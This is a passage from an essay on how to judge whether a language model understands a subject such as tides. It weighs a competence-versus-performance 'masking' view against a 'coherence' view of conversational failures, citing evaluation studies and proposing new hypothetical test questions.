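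On what might be called the masking view, the model understands tides but the conversation hides it, so these failures are not evidence about its grasp of the subject. On the coherence view, understanding includes following a conversation and noticing when a new question exposes an earlier mistake. If so, an examiner who discounts the failures assumes what the interrogation was meant to test.

### Knowing more than one shows

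The masking view rests on the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. Competence is what a person, animal or machine knows, and performance is what it does when it uses that knowledge. Fluent speakers know the grammar of their language but still misspeak and get lost in long sentences, because their memory and attention are limited.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this to machines with two examples from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in the air than at one in which it rests on a surface. They apparently expect objects to fall, and drop toys because they can't control their hands well. In the other example, people raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him sign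 language, since a chimpanzee's throat may be unsuited to speech. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees really lack the capacity for language. A fairer test can therefore provide evidence that an ability is present or that it is missing. If a fresh context is the fairer test, the 22 follow-ups resemble the dropped toys, and the 20 that the model got wrong in both conditions resemble Nim's failure to learn grammar.

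Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers use the distinction between performance and competence mainly to explain away models' successes. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test of that ability. A test may impose an auxiliary task demand, which is a requirement that lowers performance but is conceptually independent of the ability being tested.

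### Hu and Frank's experiment

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether such demands hurt weak models more than strong ones, as they hurt young children more than older ones. They measured four abilities in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding and a less demanding test for each ability.

| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Smaller gap in larger models? |
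|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Write the next digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | Not significantly |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Probability of the word after a question asking what comes next | Probability of the word directly after the passage | Yes |
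| Recognising a grammatical sentence | Say which of two sentences is better | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Yes |

In one of the problems that have a tempting wrong answer, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though many people would say $3.

Models generally did better on the less demanding tests. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, on the digit and word-prediction tasks at ten stages of its training, and the less demanding tests revealed both abilities earlier. A model that guesses between two listed answers gets half of them right, whereas one that has to write the answer gets almost none, so guessing may have widened the gap in the first two rows, but it can't explain the gap in the other two.

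Hu and Frank distinguish demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make a sum harder, while turning the sum into a story adds a demand without changing the arithmetic. They admit that their idea of a demand is informal.

### From test formats to long conversations

Applied to an interrogation, the argument has four steps:

1. The examiner wants to know how well the model understands tides.
2. A late follow-up also requires the model to read a history, work out which conditions still apply and disregard its own mistakes.
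3. These requirements lower its accuracy, since it answers the same question correctly in a fresh context.
4. It is possible to understand tides and still be bad at meeting these requirements, so they are auxiliary.

The controls establish the third step. The fourth is an assumption, and it is exactly what the coherence view denies.

The analogy with Hu and Frank's experiment is also imperfect. In the digit test, the answers in both formats come from the same set of probabilities, which the model computes from the same problem, so the model can have knowledge that doesn't appear in what it writes. A conversation changes the input, and therefore the probabilities. After four turns about the Earth's spin, the right answer may have become less likely, so a better way of reading out the answer might not recover it.

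If conversation affected models the way some test formats do, stronger models should lose less performance in it. This roughly holds as conversations get longer, but not reliably when information is missing or when the conversation contains the model's own mistakes.

A better comparison may be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic interference, in which one process disrupts another. They describe small networks that had learned a general method for a kind of addition but still got new problems wrong, because memorised examples interfered until further training removed them. An early mistake in the conversation might likewise interfere with a sound understanding of tides.

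But their own account makes this harder to maintain. They say a task makes a real extra demand on a system if the failure comes from parts that don't contribute to its normal successes. A model's tendency to continue from what it has just read is one of the main reasons it can answer questions at all. When that tendency makes it repeat a mistake, the failure comes from something that also contributes to its normal successes.

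### Why coherence might be part of understanding

The best case for the coherence view comes from philosophers and linguists who think of understanding as something people do together. Schlangen (2023), in *On General Language Understanding*, distinguishes between treating an answer as a symptom and treating it as a signal. A benchmark treats it as a symptom of the system's state and compares it with the expected answer. An answer treated as a signal is a commitment to other people, who can challenge it, ask for reasons and hold someone responsible if the reasons are poor. Schlangen argues that people need the signal in most real situations. Conversation also involves asking for clarification and being able to use a fact later once one has accepted it.

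This gives the coherence view a strong argument about interrogations. Understanding an explanation means knowing what follows from it and what it rules out. A candidate who says that the Earth's spin causes the far-side bulge is committed to the bulge disappearing if the Earth stopped spinning. When the examiner asks about that case, a candidate who understands tides has a chance to see that something is wrong with the explanation. Follow-up questions exist to give candidates that chance, which they lose if the examiner deletes the explanation before asking.

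Research on human conversation supports part of this. According to *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, listeners who repeat what someone said show only that they were paying attention, while those who paraphrase it show how they understood it. Listeners who state an inference also show what they think follows from it in that context.

Sceptics have long treated incoherent conversation as strong evidence against understanding. In the 1990s, the Loebner Prize invited programs to take the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* recounts that leading researchers called the contest an embarrassment because no program could hold a decent conversation for five minutes. Non-sceptics can value conversation too. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* argues that models do understand and that much of intelligence is "inherently dialogic".

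Some versions of the coherence view are no use to an examiner. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that speakers keep score of what each is committed to and entitled to say. Fenoglio argues that making a commitment requires a position among people who can challenge and sanction one another, and that no behaviour could show that a model has such a position. If so, answering a thousand follow-ups consistently would be no better evidence of commitment than contradicting itself at once. Schlangen also doubts that commitment can exist without human involvement. An examiner who adopts the coherence view therefore needs a more modest version, in which a commitment is an earlier answer that later answers should be consistent with or openly correct.

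Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, provide evidence that fits this version, though not from long conversations. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were right 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model still failed 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce an example, 40% of those that asked it to edit one, and about 28% of those that asked it to classify one, where guessing would have failed 50%. Mancoridis and colleagues attribute the failures partly to incoherence, meaning that a model's ideas of a concept conflict with one another. Some of the tasks have auxiliary demands; finding a rhyme, for example, requires knowing how words sound. Newer models may do better.

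### Four kinds of failure

Neither view is right about every failure, and the kind of mistake often shows which one fits.

The masking view is mostly right when the model misreads an elliptical question. Suppose the model takes "And without the Moon?" to be about an Earth that still doesn't rotate. The Sun's two bulges would each pass a given coast about once a year, so "no tides" would be a nearly correct answer, but to a question the examiner didn't mean to ask. Liu and colleagues note that models often take a fragment as confirming their earlier assumptions when the user meant to correct them. Training can also close most of the gap on sharded tasks while adding hardly any knowledge of the subject. A good conversationalist would have asked what the examiner meant, so the failure counts against the model's conversational skill, but it is little evidence about whether the model understands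 tides.

The same defence doesn't apply to standalone questions. Liu and colleagues' formula assumes that once a model has worked out what the user wants, the rest of the conversation doesn't affect its answer. That assumption is false when a model gets a standalone question wrong because of its own earlier mistake.

Suppose the examiner says that the Earth doesn't rotate in any of the remaining questions, and three turns later the model explains a tide by the Earth's daily rotation. Schlangen's point about accepted facts applies, since the model should still be able to use what it was told. But the stipulation is an arbitrary rule of the exercise, and human candidates often have the question paper in front of them. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar mismatch between the conditions for people and models in tests of complicated sentences. People had outperformed models, but only the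 people had received instructions, practice and feedback. Once the models got a few examples, they did at least as well.

This again favours the masking view, provided that the model succeeds when the question repeats the stipulation. If it still explains tides by rotation when a fresh question includes the stipulation that the Earth doesn't rotate, it is probably repeating the textbook explanation, but that failure isn't confined to conversation.

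GPT-4 defended an error that it recognised elsewhere when it gave 13 as a factor of 9677 and then, in a new session, denied that it was one. On the masking view, the second answer shows that the model had the knowledge all along. Mancoridis and colleagues interpret the same kind of pattern in the opposite way. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that they didn't. They argue that no human misunderstanding would produce this combination of answers.

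Both readings are partly right because they concern different claims. The model produces the fact when asked, so an examiner can't conclude that it lacks the fact. But the model didn't use the fact when it mattered, and someone who understands an explanation should be able to check it against what they know. If the claim is about understanding the explanation, the coherence view is better here.

A model may fail to notice that two of its answers conflict. Suppose it says that both tidal bulges stay in line with the Moon, and also that the Earth's spin causes the far one. These answers conflict because spin would push water outwards all around the equator, not just on the side away from the Moon. This kind of failure supports the coherence view most clearly. A fresh context contains only one answer, so it can't test whether the model notices a conflict, and a correct answer there doesn't cancel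 the failure.

The examiner can still learn more by putting the two statements side by side in a fresh context and asking whether both can be true. If the model finds no conflict, it doesn't understand how the two ideas are related, and even a supporter of the masking view should count that against its understanding of tides. If it identifies the conflict at once, it can recognise the contradiction but didn't check for it during the conversation.

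Examiners should apply whichever view they take to both models and people. Human candidates also contradict themselves in long oral examinations. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against excusing human slips as mere performance errors while demanding near-perfect accuracy from models.

### What a correct standalone answer leaves open

A correct answer in a fresh context doesn't prove understanding, contrary to the masking view, because the model may have remembered the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that neither a single success nor a single failure establishes whether a model has an ability.

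Isolated questions are especially easy to answer from memory. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour. It would pass a Turing test of that length without any intelligence. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, replies that the machine's size would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so no machine that could physically exist would pass the test by storing replies.

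For example, if an examiner can choose from 1,000 questions at each turn, there are 1,000⁵, or a million billion, possible conversations of five questions. A machine that answers from memory needs a stored answer for each of them if the fifth answer depends on everything before it, but only 1,000 answers for a conversation of any length if every question stands alone. Controls that reword follow-ups to stand alone therefore remove what made them hard to answer from memory. Language models can recombine what they have learned, so the difference is much smaller for them, but standalone questions are still easier.

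In Turing's viva, the question about Christmas depends on the witness's earlier answer. The witness has just objected to a comparison with a winter's day, and must defend that objection when the interrogator mentions Christmas. A standalone version would have to state the objection first, which would give the witness the position it was supposed to work out.

Mancoridis and colleagues add a reason to trust correct answers less when they come from a model. They call a set of questions a keystone if only people who understand a concept can answer all of them correctly. A person who passes is therefore guaranteed to sort every other example correctly too. This guarantee depends on people misunderstanding the concept in only a limited number of ways. A model may misunderstand it in a way that no person would, and still pass.

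A correct answer is stronger evidence of understanding when the question is unfamiliar. Suppose a model that understands tides answers correctly 90% of the time. If a model that only recites would get a new question right 20% of the time, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the model being tested understands them by 4.5. If the question is common in textbooks and the reciting model would get it right 75% of the time, the factor is only 1.2.

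### Whether new hypothetical cases restore the test

An examiner might reply that a standalone question can describe a situation the model has never met. It then can't rely on a remembered answer, and no conversation is needed. This is a good reply, but the case has to be really new. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model which has seen three school arithmetic problems of a certain kind may have to reason about the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can probably complete the next from habit. What would happen to the tides without the Moon is a popular question, so it may test memory after all. A less familiar one would be:

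> Suppose the Earth rotated once a day and had two moons of equal mass. Both orbit above the equator at the same distance, always a quarter of a circle apart. Ignoring the Sun, how many high tides would a coast have each day?

In the simple textbook theory, the answer is no high tides. Each moon alone would cause two a day, but one moon's high tides coincide with the other's low tides and cancel them. A model that has only memorised "two high tides per moon" might answer four. The cancellation works only if each moon raises a bulge on both sides of the Earth, so the question also tests the point the model got wrong in the interrogation.

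However, new cases can bring new auxiliary demands. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about puzzles in which a model has to identify how one string of letters changes and apply the same change to another. Models did as well as people with the normal alphabet but worse when researchers rearranged it. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the rearranged alphabet required counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Similarly, a model might fail the question about two moons because of the geometry. The examiner can check by asking it to add two equal waves whose crests and troughs coincide, without mentioning tides. If it can do that but still fails the question about the moons, geometry is a less likely explanation.

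Hypothetical cases therefore restore much of the protection against memorised answers. They can also test coherence to some extent, because the examiner can ask several in separate contexts and check whether one explanation fits all the answers. But they can't test whether a model notices, without any hint, that a new question undermines something it said earlier. Even placing the two statements side by side is a hint. An examiner who cares about that ability has to ask the question in the conversation and count a failure there against the model's understanding.
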